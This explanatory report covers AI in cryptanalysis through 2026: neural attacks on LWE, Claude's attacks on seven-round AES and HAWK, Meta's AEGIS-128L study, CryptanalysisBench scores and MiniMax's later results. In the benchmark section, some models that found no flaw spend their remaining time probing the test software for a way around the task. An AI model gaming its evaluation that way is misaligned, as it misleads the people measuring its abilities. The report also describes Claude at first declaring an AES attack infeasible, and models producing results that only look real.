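| FRESCA, 2024 (*Salsa Fresca*) | 1,024 | 50 bits | Mostly zeros, with some 1s and −1s |
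| Kyber sizes, 2024 (Wenger and colleagues) | 512 | 12 bits | Up to 9 non-zero entries |
| Smallest standard Kyber | 512 | 12 bits | About 352 non-zero entries |
| Largest standard Kyber | 1,024 | 12 bits | About 640 non-zero entries |

A larger modulus makes LWE easier, and the modulus had grown from 9 bits to 50 by 2024, so the dimension column overstates how close the attack had come to the standard. With Kyber's real modulus, the attack recovered secrets with at most nine non-zero entries, and at nine it succeeded in only one attempt out of ten. The chance that a randomly generated secret for the smallest version of Kyber has 11 or fewer non-zero entries is about 1 in 2^773.

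SALSA also compared poorly with other methods. In the 2024 tests, it took 36 hours on the smallest Kyber setting, using more than 3,000 processors for lattice reduction and 256 graphics chips for training. Cool & Cruel used the same kind of lattice reduction but replaced the neural network with brute-force guessing and linear regression. It recovered secrets with 11 non-zero entries in 28 hours, using 161 processors for the lattice reduction.

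Wenger and colleagues also found that the network never recovered a secret with more than three non-zero entries in the positions that lattice reduction had left large. Lattice reduction, the conventional step, evidently accounted for most of the attack's success.

SALSA and Cool & Cruel both beat uSVP, an established lattice attack that recovered nothing in more than 1,100 hours, but uSVP turned out to be a weak baseline. *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE* (Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the tests and showed that Cool & Cruel, which had outperformed SALSA, was a version of an attack Martin Albrecht published in 2017. Pulles and Vié (2025), in *Accelerating the primal hybrid attack against sparse LWE using GPUs*, then ran a better implementation of another conventional attack on the same problems. This attack succeeded significantly more often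 than Cool & Cruel on almost all of them and used less hardware.

### Language models on classical ciphers

Other researchers tested whether general-purpose language models could decrypt messages directly. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, encrypted 501 texts with each of nine methods and asked several models, most of them from 2024, for the original. These are the shares that three of the models got exactly right, with no examples to work from:

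| Cipher | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesar (shifts every letter three places) | 98% | 66% | 3% |
| Atbash (reverses the alphabet) | 92% | 12% | 0% |
| Vigenère (shifts letters according to a keyword) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| AES | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RSA | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Maskey and colleagues concluded that language models can decrypt only messages encrypted with methods that appear in their training text, and cannot generalise to arbitrary letter substitutions. For these models, which answered in at most 1,536 tokens (word fragments), that was a reasonable conclusion from the Vigenère scores, since people have known how to break that cipher since the nineteenth century.

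The zeros for AES and RSA are much less informative. The test labelled both ciphers "hard", but the AES texts used a random 128-bit key, so no person or machine could have decrypted them. The RSA problem was a classroom exercise with a modulus of 3,233, which is 53 × 61. Anyone with the public key could factor it by hand and work out the private key. A few lines of code would do it instantly, but the models had to attempt it without a computer.

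### A poor forecast of 2026

Someone extrapolating from this work in 2025 would probably have expected AI to contribute little to cryptanalysis for years. That forecast has held so far for networks trained on cipher data, but it failed for AI in general within about a year. The 2026 attacks on AES and HAWK came from a language model that could reason at length and write and run code.

Gohr's 200-fold speedup is similar in size to Claude's speedup of 200 to 800 times on seven-round AES, but the two results differ in who did the research. Gohr chose the learning task, designed the attack around the network, and called manual cryptanalysis "crucial" to the result. His 2019 attack was therefore good evidence that neural networks could help cryptanalysts, but weak evidence that an AI could do their job.

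The tests on Caesar and Vigenère ciphers used the right kind of system, a language model, but they measured how well it could decrypt text without tools, which is not how human cryptanalysts work. Scores on programming and mathematics tests would probably have been a better guide to what language models could do in cryptanalysis, even though those tests contain no ciphers.

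## The 2026 AI attacks on seven-round AES, HAWK and other ciphers

Anthropic announced the AES and HAWK attacks on 28 July 2026, along with early results on five other designs, all the work of Claude Mythos Preview. These are the four largest results that Anthropic reported:

| Target | What Claude attacked | Full-strength version | Best attack before | Claude's attack | Can it run to the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
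| AES-128 | 7 rounds | 10 rounds | 2^99 steps | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 steps | No |
| HAWK | HAWK-256 | HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 | 2^64 steps | 2^38 steps | Yes |
| LEA | 13 rounds | 24 rounds | 2^98 pairs of plaintexts, 2^86 steps | Under 2^30 plaintexts, under an hour on a desktop | Yes |
| Serpent-128 | 6 rounds | 32 rounds | Over 2^70 pairs of plaintexts, 2^90 decryptions | Practical, exact cost unpublished | Yes |

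Claude also sped up attacks on the stream cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1, but by less than a factor of ten. None of the results threatens a system in use.

The LEA attack is the largest improvement in the table. The earlier attack on 13 rounds needed more data than anyone could ever collect, while the new one needs about a billion plaintexts. Anthropic was still studying how much data the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover and how it extends to 14 rounds. Anthropic released code for the HAWK attack, so anyone can test it, but at the time of the announcement it had not published the LEA and Serpent attacks.

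### How much faster is the AES attack?

The 200 to 800 times speed-up applies to only one of the attack's resource requirements. The best earlier attack of this kind, from 2013, tried all 256 values of a certain key byte to make a comparison at one stage. Claude found a way to make the comparison without knowing that byte. The new comparison takes a lot of computation, so Claude also needed several optimisations to keep most of the gain.

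The attack still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a walkthrough of the result, estimates that just transmitting them at a terabyte per second would take roughly 20 trillion years. Cryptanalysts often rate an attack by the largest of its time, data and memory requirements, and Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that the attack is no improvement by this measure. They therefore give a second version that uses less data and more memory. Its largest requirement is 2^96.3, about 6.5 times lower than the 2^99 of the 2013 attack.

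Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering, doubted that even the gain in time was fully real, since nobody can run the attack. Nasr and Carlini had tried to address this doubt by timing the two operations that the attack repeats most. Their measurements implied that it was about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published, and about 115 times faster when they gave the older attack the same programming optimisations. Some of the 360-fold speed-up therefore comes from better programming, but most comes from the new idea.

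### Did Claude cut HAWK's strength in half?

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. In May 2026 NIST advanced it to the third round of a competition for additional signature schemes. It was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine that advanced, according to The Hacker News (2026). HAWK's designers published HAWK-256, a version too small for real use, as a target for cryptanalysts.

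An attacker can try to forge HAWK signatures by searching for very short vectors in a lattice, but the work grows exponentially with the lattice's dimension. In their paper *HAWK*, Van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could work in half the dimension. That would reduce the work to its square root or less, at least halving the number of security bits. The scheme seemed safe because nobody had found a usable symmetry, but Claude found one.

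Straznickas and Weis, in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, report recovering working secret keys for two HAWK-256 public keys. Each recovery took a few hours on one 96-core server. They did not attempt HAWK-512, the smallest size meant for real use, but estimated what it would cost in gates, meaning elementary logic operations:

| Estimate | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|
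| Designers' estimate before the attack | 2^150 gates | 2^288 gates |
| New attack, cautious estimate | At most 2^108 gates | At most 2^182 gates |
| New attack, by the designers' own methods | About 2^81 gates | About 2^147 gates |

Anthropic described the result as "effectively cutting its key strength in half", and *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the phrase. On the cautious estimate, HAWK-512 keeps 72% of its bits of security and HAWK-1024 keeps 63%. These figures are above half partly because the cautious estimate allows for about four million lattice searches, while the designers had assumed 512. On the less cautious estimate, the two sizes keep 54% and 51%, so "half" fairly describes what the attack probably does, though Straznickas and Weis could not guarantee that large a reduction.

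Aumasson says HAWK-512's security fell "from its 128-bit target to at most 108 bits", which understates the damage. The 128 counts whole encryptions, each of which takes thousands of gates, while the 108 counts single gates. The attack removes 42 bits of security when the strength before and after is measured in gates.

The phrase can also mislead readers who take "half the strength" to mean "twice as easy to break". Removing 42 bits reduces the computation the attack needs by a factor of about four trillion, but 2^108 gates is still far beyond any computer.

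The HAWK-256 figures have a smaller problem. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), an analysis on a post-quantum security site, points out that the fall from 2^64 to 2^38 appears in Anthropic's blog post but not in the paper. For a single lattice search, the paper gives a fall from 2^62 to 2^38 under one way of counting and from 2^74 to 2^52 under another.

HAWK-256 is a much better guide to full-strength HAWK than seven-round AES is to full AES. Straznickas and Weis proved that the method works at every size of HAWK, so only the amount of computation changes. On a single processor core, their program took 0.7 seconds, 1.4 seconds, 19 seconds and 8.6 minutes for four smaller sizes, each double the one before. By the paper's gate counts, one lattice search for HAWK-512 takes about 17 billion times as much work as one for HAWK-256. If the whole attack scaled the same way,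 three hours on that server would become about six million years for HAWK-512.

HAWK's designers could restore the lost security by roughly doubling the size of its keys, but the scheme's main attraction was that it was small and fast. Green thinks NIST is now very unlikely to standardise it. An attack can therefore end a proposed design's chances of adoption long before anyone can run it on the full-strength version.

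A second AI system attacked HAWK in the same month. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate*, an anonymous preprint dated 17 July described a weaker attack by a different route, and the cryptographer Hengyi Luo later wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced it with minimal human guidance. The second attack makes it less likely that Anthropic's result was a fluke or depended on one company's methods. It also suggests that HAWK was an unusually good target. Van Gent and Pulles had already shown what an attacker needed to find, and NIST had publicly asked for more study of the assumption that failed.

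### A week to find, a month to check

Each of the two main attacks cost about $100,000 in computing at Anthropic's list prices. The HAWK attack took about 60 hours, including the time Claude spent checking its own work. The researcher running it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

Claude needed about a week for the AES attack and produced about a billion tokens of output. The $100,000 does not include the several hundred hours that two researchers then spent, over nearly a month, learning enough cryptography to be confident that the attack was correct.

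The difference comes from what can be run. Running the HAWK program is enough to check it, but for AES, Nasr and Carlini had to assemble the evidence in pieces:

- They ran the whole attack on the miniature AES with a 24-bit key, and it recovered all eight keys they tried.
- They ran it on real seven-round AES with two shortcuts, and it recovered 50 keys out of 50. The shortcuts replaced the two steps that are too large to run: building the full lookup table and finding a rare pair of messages that the attack depends on.
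- They tried all 4.3 billion possible values of four key bytes, and only the correct value produced a match.
- They used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify a limit on false matches.

Nasr and Carlini explain a gap in the Lean proof. It assumes that wrong guesses produce random-looking data, and it covers a longer version of the fingerprint than the one the attack stores. The evidence for the false-match rate of the attack as designed comes from experiments. Six outside cryptographers commented on an early draft, including Patrick Derbez and Jérémy Jean, who developed the 2013 attack with one other researcher. All this makes a serious error unlikely, but it is a different kind of evidence from running a program that recovers a key.

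Green calls checking results the bottleneck. In his experience, models are good at producing real results but much better at producing ones that only look real, which makes human experts more necessary. On NIST's post-quantum cryptography forum, the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen argued that AI-assisted attacks should always come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a scaled-down target. Nasr and Carlini estimate that automatic checking would have let them produce their paper ten times faster.

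Some researchers already build the checks into the search. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Naskrecki, 2026) describes AI agents that must return each candidate attack with code and a concrete example of the failure. A researcher then decides whether it amounts to a break. Eight published constructions failed at their stated parameters or claims. This approach favours attacks that produce a concrete example and would be a poor fit for the AES attack.

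Weakened versions are therefore useful for checking attacks, which has little to do with forecasting. A cipher with a 24-bit key can be broken without an AI, but running an attack on one can expose mistakes that would go unnoticed in an argument about 2^89 steps.

### When the model says it cannot be done

Claude ended its first runs on AES by advising that another target be chosen. In one run, it reported that there was "nothing easy to find" in "the most-studied block cipher in existence".

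The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible, so they don't try, and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote the instructions for its own agents, telling them to look for new ideas, and found some leads on six rounds. The researcher asked why Claude shouldn't try seven. Over the next three days the researcher sent three more substantive messages. One told Claude to look for new attacks instead of simple ones, one refused its request to switch ciphers, and one repeated that the aim was proper research, not easy results. None of these messages contained any cryptography, and three days later Claude had the central idea.

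Someone who had stopped after the first runs would have recorded a misleading failure. How much a failure should lower a forecast depends on how often a capable system would fail under the same conditions. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can improve an attack, and that an incapable model would always fail. If a capable model fails nine times out of ten on a first attempt, a failure should lower the forecast only to 47%. If a capable model would fail just one time in five after a long, well-funded search, a failure after such a search should lower it to 17%. These percentages are invented, but the AES runs show that a quick failure on a hard research problem can provide almost no evidence that a model is incapable.

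A model's statement that a problem is impossible is even weaker evidence than a failed search. Claude's pessimistic assessment reasonably summarized the literature on AES but poorly predicted what Claude could do.

Claude also nearly missed the HAWK attack. One of its agents considered the key idea and rejected it as infeasible before a second agent found a way to make it work. With only one agent, the search might have ended at that rejection.

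Not every failure hides an ability, though. Sometimes there is nothing to find, however long people urge the model on. Anthropic's announcement lists successes but doesn't count the targets on which similar persistence failed, so a forecaster cannot use it to estimate how often pushing works. Naskrecki does report three targets on which the agents found no attack. A model pushed for a publishable result may also produce a convincing wrong one, which somebody then has to check.

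Besides encouraging Claude, the researchers built the system, chose the problem, rejected easier ones and decided when a result was worth pursuing. The evidence supports the claim that Claude can produce the central idea of a cryptanalysis paper, but it is weaker evidence that Claude would have chosen to look for one.

### Meta's tests of AEGIS-128L

On 2 December 2026 Meta published "Using AI to Expand the Cryptanalytic Frontiers of AEGIS-128L" on its engineering blog. AEGIS-128L is a fast cipher with ten rounds of internal scrambling. Several AI models worked on it for weeks and, according to EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026), extended a statistical test to four rounds, two more than the best published result. The new test used 65,536 encryptions, while the earlier one needed every permitted input.

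Another test targeted an internal part of the cipher. It used about four billion encryptions and reached six rounds, the same number as earlier work. Two independent reviews reconstructed a proof of that result.

Doubling the number of rounds attacked matters little for the security of AEGIS-128L. The statistical tests detect a pattern but do not by themselves recover a key. They also assume that the attacker can choose an input that attackers cannot choose in real deployments. The researchers found no weakness in the full cipher.

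The study is more informative about how to use AI for this work. According to *Meta用AI测试加密算法*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), Meta first gave the models the full cipher to see whether they would report weaknesses that weren't there. It then had them analyse the reduced versions, assigned a different model to look for errors, and repeated the checks in separate environments. The search for errors refuted four claims. However, the first round of review also rejected a correct result, and it took two more rounds to correct that mistake. Meta concluded, much as Green did, that the models produce both results and errors and that the hard part is telling them apart.

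Changing which part of the input varied had a large effect on how well the tests worked, but automated tools with their usual settings gave the same result either way. Meta therefore asked whether some earlier published security evaluations measure the strength of the cipher or the limits of the tools.

If the best published attacks reflect the limits of the tools used to find them, a cipher's security margin can be smaller than it looks. The best published attack on AEGIS-128L had left a margin of eight rounds on this test, and a few weeks of work with AI reduced it to six. This is much less of a concern for AES-128, which many people have attacked with many methods. A forecaster should therefore expect AI to find more improved attacks on designs that have mostly faced standard tools.

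### How cryptographers read the results

The experts largely agree about the ciphers. Jon Callas, a cryptographer who wrote about the AES attack on a cryptography mailing list, said that collecting 2^105 plaintexts is "not going to happen in our space-time continuum". Callas (2026), *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, compares the attack unfavourably with an older one that covers all of AES-256 in about 2^100 steps. That comparison is not quite fair, because the older attack appears to be the one that needs several related keys, while Claude's needs only one.

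Aumasson made the firmest forecast, writing on 31 July that large language models "won't break any of the established cryptographic schemes". In an earlier blog post, *When will quantum break crypto?*, he named AES, SHA-256, SHA-3, BLAKE3 and ChaCha8 as designs that "won't ever be broken in a way that endangers systems using them".

He also argues that the methods for building these ciphers are sound, that researchers have already spent thousands of hours attacking them, and that cryptanalysis depends on experiments, which makes it harder for a language model. The last argument looks weak after July, since Claude designed and ran experiments throughout the AES work. His claim that symmetric ciphers lack mathematical structure also needs qualifying, because the AES attack exploits the algebra behind the table that AES uses to replace bytes. However, exploiting this structure only produced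 a faster version of an attack that was already impossible to run, which is roughly what he would have predicted.

His title and reasons concern symmetric ciphers, but the forecast covers "any" established scheme. A forecast limited to symmetric ciphers would be much better supported. The work on RSA and lattices that followed in the autumn tested the broader forecast.

Aumasson also suggests that Mythos's failure to find a stronger attack on AES may be the more significant result. This failure is some evidence that AES is sound, but the search was not well designed to provide it. Only one of the prompts Anthropic published specifies a number of rounds. It was a request for an attack on seven, and the work ended with a better seven-round attack. Nobody reported a comparable effort on eight rounds or on the full cipher. Human cryptanalysts have failed to break AES for decades, which remains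 far stronger evidence than a week of work by one model.

Opinions differ more about the AI. Callas accepted the AES attack as a real result but thought it would not have been publishable if a human had found it. He compared it to the joke about a dog that amazes a passer-by by playing checkers, even though it always loses. Aumasson disagrees, and considers the attack noteworthy whoever found it because new results on AES are rare. The joke also doesn't fit well, because Claude improved on a record that had stood for 13 years rather than only rediscovering known attacks.

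Callas was writing mainly about AES, and the case for Claude's ability rests more on HAWK. Thomas Espitau, a cryptographer who has published on HAWK, told Live Science that the attack was one of the year's most significant cryptanalytic results, if not the most significant. Roberta Faux, head of cryptography at the security company Arqit, was less impressed. She said that perhaps a few dozen people seriously examine a candidate like HAWK, so beating two years of review mostly shows how thin that review was. Green agrees that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics and mainly combined existing tools.

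Faux's point suggests that the HAWK problem was easier than it seemed, but also that AI could do more damage elsewhere, because thousands of ciphers have had less attention than HAWK. She sees the main promise in applying roughly expert-level analysis to all of them. The preliminary LEA result supports this view.

Anthropic warned against assuming that the models will plateau at this level, noting that in one year they had gone from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that experts had missed. That comparison probably exaggerates the pace, since models in tests such as the one on Caesar and Vigenère ciphers had no tools, while Mythos had code, papers and $100,000 of computing. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the claim. Green, who does not work at Anthropic, had nevertheless seen measurable progress over five months on his own research problems. He could still find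 the point at which a model went from helpful to clueless, but that point was moving, and he wrote that he saw no evidence of a ceiling.

Aumasson's forecast for symmetric ciphers could hold even if Anthropic is right about this. He expects AI to fail against them mainly because he thinks there is little left to find, in which case a better model would not help much. To change his mind, an AI would have to achieve something that was not among the July results, such as extending the best attack on AES-128 to an eighth round.

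## CryptanalysisBench: the same AI models on weakened and full-strength schemes

The AES and HAWK attacks each took days of work on a single target, and nobody gave the same model equal time on easier and harder versions for comparison. CryptanalysisBench makes that comparison. Fluri and colleagues tested five AI models on nearly 200 cryptographic schemes, including most of the unbroken ones at both full strength and in three weakened forms.

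The benchmark came out on 20 July 2026, according to The Hacker News. Anthropic helped academic researchers build it so that outsiders could measure how good language models are at cryptanalysis. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis*, called the results early but "definitely something to watch". He also wrote that Anthropic had used the benchmark to find the HAWK and AES attacks. This seems to be a mistake, because those attacks came from separate projects and HAWK is not among the benchmark's schemes.

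### How the benchmark works

Each of the 191 tasks is to attack one scheme, such as a cipher, a hash function or a signature scheme. Nearly all of the schemes were once candidates for a NIST standard, so any flaws in them are real ones that the designers overlooked.

Tier 1 contains 49 schemes with published practical attacks. Tier 2 contains 142 schemes. Fluri and colleagues found no such attack on all but four of these, and the known attacks on those four run too slowly for Tier 1. Seven of the Tier 2 schemes are well-known ciphers, including AES and ChaCha. A separate challenge set uses the same seven ciphers, each with as many rounds as the best theoretical attacks can break (seven rounds for AES).

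Fluri and colleagues reduced the number of rounds in ciphers that researchers usually study that way, so the benchmark includes AES with four, five and six rounds. For most other schemes, they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to read the specification and propose smaller parameters at three levels of difficulty. An easy variant should take 2^30 to 2^40 operations to break, a medium one 2^40 to 2^60 and a hard one 2^60 to 2^80. These ranges are only targets, because it is difficult to confirm how strong a weakened scheme is.

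The model gets the scheme's source code and two hours on eight processor cores to write an attack program. A separate system holds the secrets and answers only the queries that the rules allow. The finished program then has up to two more hours to succeed against new secrets, so a program that only stores an earlier answer will fail. In some tasks, the program must tell two cases apart, and a guess would be right half the time. To pass, it must answer correctly in at least 17 of 20 trials, which random guessing would achieve about once in 770 attempts.

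This check needs no human judge, but it works only for practical attacks. Claude's attack on seven-round AES would score nothing, because no program could finish running it.

### The scores

Each model had two attempts at every task, and a task counted as solved if either attempt succeeded. Mythos 5 belongs to the same family as the model that attacked AES and HAWK. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it.

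| Model | Tier 1 | Tier 2, easy | Tier 2, medium | Tier 2, hard | Tier 2, full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% |

Two stronger candidates, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, are missing because their safeguards blocked the tests.

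Mythos 5's percentages correspond to 50 schemes broken in the easy form, 33 in the medium form, 24 in the hard form and 12 at full strength. The full-strength figure is out of 135 schemes, which excludes the seven well-known ciphers. The decline looks fairly gentle. The model broke about a quarter as many schemes at full strength as in the easy form, and a forecaster might expect a somewhat better model to keep narrowing that difference.

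That forecast would rest on a mistaken assumption, because most of the 12 full-strength wins differ in kind from the 50 easy ones, not only in difficulty.

### What the models actually broke

Fluri and colleagues read the models' working and sorted the Tier 2 wins into four kinds:

- a flaw in the scheme's design
- a gap in its specification, which lets a programmer follow the specification faithfully and still produce something insecure
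- a coding error in the official software, which contradicts a clear specification
- a scaling artefact, which exists only because of the weakening

Between them, the five models broke 14 different schemes at full strength. Ten were broken through coding errors, two through gaps in the specification, and only two, SpoC and KINDI, through a flaw in the design.

Mythos 5 found both design flaws, so the other ten schemes it broke at full strength fell to flaws in their code or specifications. GPT-5.5 broke ten schemes at full strength but found no design flaws in them.

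On the weakened versions the mixture was very different. Most of the wins there were real cryptanalysis, using textbook methods that the smaller parameters had made fast enough to run. Combining the success rates with the number of wins that Fluri and colleagues class as cryptanalysis gives this breakdown for Mythos 5 (they don't give one for the medium variants):

| Mythos 5's wins | Easy | Hard | Full strength |
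|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the design | 38 | about 8 | 2 |
| Everything else | 12 | about 16 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 24 | 12 |

Successful attacks on the design fell 19-fold, from 38 to two, while the total fell only about fourfold. The number of other successful attacks hardly changed, probably because a coding error usually stays in the software whatever the key size, so models can exploit it at every level of difficulty. These attacks keep the overall success rate from falling further and make the decline look smoother than it is.

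This is even clearer for the other four models. Their totals on the hard variants were between 10 and 12, but each managed real cryptanalysis on essentially one.

Designers generally know these textbook attacks and choose parameters large enough to make them infeasible, so the attacks are unlikely to work on full-strength schemes. A model that runs one on a shrunken scheme shows real skill in recognising and programming the right method, but designers learn nothing new from the result.

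The difficulty levels are also uneven across schemes. At a billion steps a second per core, eight cores can perform about 2^46 steps in two hours, and the hard range starts at about 20,000 times that many. Breaking a hard variant therefore means either that the model found a much better attack than the target allowed for or that the variant was weaker than intended. For AES, however, "hard" means six rounds, which a known attack breaks in about 2^40 steps, roughly where the other schemes' easy range ends. AES also becomes enormously harder to break between six rounds and seven, so an average over 140 schemes can change gradually with difficulty even if results on individual schemes change abruptly.

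### The two design flaws

SpoC is an encryption scheme for small devices and was a candidate for a NIST standard. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same attack on the unmodified scheme, which recovers the full 128-bit key with only two queries. Earlier published attacks either worked only on versions with fewer steps or needed large amounts of data against a smaller variant.

The flaw is in how SpoC uses its scrambling step. The scrambling is sound as far as anyone knows, so adding more of it would not have helped. Someone who judged SpoC's security margin by the number of steps that earlier attacks had reached would have thought it comfortable, and this attack would have surprised them.

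KINDI is a public-key scheme whose designers left out a standard safeguard to save time. They included a proof that it was secure anyway, but one claim in the proof was false, and Mythos 5 exploited the error to recover the secret key. Aumasson is very sceptical about AI breaking symmetric ciphers, but he expects language models to find errors in security proofs, like the one in KINDI's.

The eight constructions that failed in Naskrecki's tests show much the same pattern. Each failed "one level above its supporting assumption", meaning that the mistake was in what the designers had built on the hard mathematical problem, which itself remained unbroken.

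Shrinking a scheme mainly makes the underlying problem easier, but the full-strength successes mostly came from finding mistakes in the proofs, the code and the way the parts fit together. A high score on weakened versions is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will find such mistakes. Sonnet 5 found the flaw in SpoC and Opus 4.8 didn't, even though Opus had done real cryptanalysis on the easy variants of more schemes (21 against 17). Two design flaws are too few to establish how closely the two abilities are related.

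### Flaws that the weakening created

Mersenne-756839, another NIST candidate, shows how a scaling artefact arises. The weakening procedure shrank one parameter but kept the original size of a memory block that depends on it. Any attack that exploits this mismatch works only on the weakened version, because the sizes match in the original.

Each model had eight or nine wins of this kind, mostly on easy variants. If each involved a different scheme, they would make up about a seventh of the 61 schemes that Mythos 5 broke in at least one form, but at least a third of the 24 that GLM-5.2 broke. Counting them therefore inflates the weaker models' totals by a larger proportion and makes the gap between models look smaller than it is.

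The models broke both the weakened and full-strength versions of the hash function Twister, but for reasons unrelated to its design. The weakened version had the artefact that cut messages short, and the official full-strength software had a separate error that also made it skip parts of a message. In a simple comparison, Twister would count as a scheme where success transferred from the weakened version to the original.

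Fluri and colleagues removed the artefacts by examining how each attack worked. The automatic check could not detect them because it only tests whether a program wins. Anyone who uses a benchmark of weakened problems without a similar audit is likely to overestimate what the models can do.

### More time

Another problem is the two-hour limit, since the AES attack took about a week. Fluri and colleagues reran the whole benchmark with Mythos 5, giving it sixteen hours per task.

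| Time allowed | Tier 1 | Easy | Medium | Hard | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 85.7% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% |
| 16 hours | 95.9% | 48.6% | 30.7% | 22.5% | 15.6% |

The full-strength score rose by three quarters, from 12 schemes to 21, while the scores on weakened versions rose by only about a third. Most of the nine additional schemes were broken through coding errors, so the larger percentage increase is not good evidence that full-strength schemes were coming within reach.

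The extra time mainly helped Mythos 5 finish attacks it had already thought of. Across the benchmark, 57 tasks changed from failure to success, and in about 49 of them Mythos 5 had already found the weakness during the two-hour run. For example, no model broke SIKE in two hours, but Mythos 5 built the 2022 attack and broke it after 8.9 hours. The original result of zero out of five mostly reflected how long that attack takes to program and run.

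The instructions also told every model that an efficient attack on its scheme existed, though for most full-strength Tier 2 schemes nobody knows whether that is true. This probably helped prevent models from giving up early, a problem Anthropic's researchers saw with AES, but it also gave the models a reason to keep looking for any way to succeed. When they found no flaw in a full-strength scheme, some spent much of their remaining time probing the test software for a way around the task.

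### Did the models remember the attacks?

Almost every Tier 1 attack is old and public, so a model could have learned it in training. The exception is the attack on AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. Alex Biryukov, Pablo García Fernández and Aleksei Udovenko published an efficient attack on its core in May 2026. As far as their developers disclose, the tested models' training data ends in January 2026 or earlier.

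The attack applies when someone reuses one secret under many public settings, and it becomes harder as the number of settings falls. Biryukov and colleagues describe a simple method that needs about 109 settings and a more sophisticated one that works with as few as 11. Fluri and colleagues tested six models (the original five and Claude Opus 4.7) with five different limits:

| Settings allowed | Models that recovered the secret |
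|---|---|
| About 256 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 |
| 150 | Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 25 | Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| 15 | None |
| 11 | None |

No model came up with the sophisticated method, the main idea of the recent research paper, even at the higher limits, where it is also the fastest. This suggests that the models hadn't seen the paper. But the two that succeeded with 25 settings could do more than repeat known work. They improved on the simple method with a trick that isn't in the paper, reducing the number of settings needed from about 109 to about 24.

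The failures at 15 should count more against the models than the failures at 11. The published attack takes about an hour with 15 settings, so a model could have run it in the time allowed. With 11 it takes about 33 hours, so even a model that knew the attack would have failed under the benchmark's usual time limit.

The results are also noisy. Mythos 5 succeeded with 25 settings but failed with 256, even though it could have ignored the extra ones. A single failure on one version is weak evidence of whether the same model can solve a harder version of the problem.

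Fluri and colleagues also gave three models a description of the known attack on each Tier 1 scheme. Opus 4.8 improved from 36 schemes to 45, but Sonnet 5 gained only three and Mythos 5 only two. The models never opened the description on close to half of the tasks they solved. The stronger models evidently had less trouble knowing an attack than getting it to work. Memorisation is therefore a smaller worry than it first seems, though this experiment can't show how many of the original Tier 1 successes came from memory.

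### MiniMax's results in November

On 20 November 2026, four months after the benchmark's release, the Chinese AI company MiniMax announced results from an unreleased model it calls MIM. The company used the same setup on Tier 2, and the most important successes were on schemes that had resisted design-level attacks in July.

| Scheme | Best full-strength result in July | MIM's full-strength result |
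|---|---|---|
| Waterfall-256 (hash function) | None, though Mythos 5 broke the hard variant | Collisions in 0.045 seconds |
| Blender-256 (hash function) | Coding error only | Collisions in 0.36 to 2.3 seconds by attacking the design |
| LOCKER (public-key scheme) | Coding error only | Shared secret recovered in 2 seconds, after fixing errors in the code |
| ROLLO-I-128 (public-key scheme) | Not a separate task | Working secret key recovered in about 6 seconds |

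Waterfall, Blender and LOCKER bring the number of full-strength benchmark schemes that AI has broken by attacking their design from two to at least five. MiniMax gives examples of its Tier 2 results but no success rate, so they can't be compared directly with Mythos 5's 8.9%.

MIM also exploited more than a dozen unreported coding errors, which should be counted separately. A mistyped symbol in the official code for the signature scheme DRS let MIM forge signatures. It also found errors in the software for several other schemes, including RQC, LAC, KCL, LEDAkem and ISAP. ISAP had been a finalist in NIST's competition for cryptography on small devices, so even a design that passes several rounds of review can come with faulty code.

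LOCKER is the most interesting case for forecasting. By MiniMax's account, the attack's central calculation originally needed 42 petabytes of memory, and MIM reduced that to 58 megabytes, about 700 million times less. An attack that looks infeasible at full size can become easy if someone finds a better way to organise the computation. The expectation that attacks on weakened schemes won't carry over to the originals is therefore only as reliable as the estimates of the computing resources they would need.

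高 (2026), in *国产模型扎进 AI4S 深水区，几毫秒破译尘封18年密码学悬案*, compares MIM's successes with the 6 to 12 full-strength schemes that each model broke in July. The comparison understates the change, because most of those earlier wins came from coding errors. The headline, however, overstates the achievement by presenting Waterfall as an 18-year-old mystery. Waterfall never got past the first round of the SHA-3 competition, so eighteen years without a practical attack is much weaker evidence of security for Waterfall than for AES.

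It is unclear how much of the change came from a better model, because MiniMax may also have spent more effort on promising targets, and its research team organised and verified the findings. But the July results already showed that models often found a weakness and then ran out of time, so rapid improvement on neglected schemes should not be very surprising.

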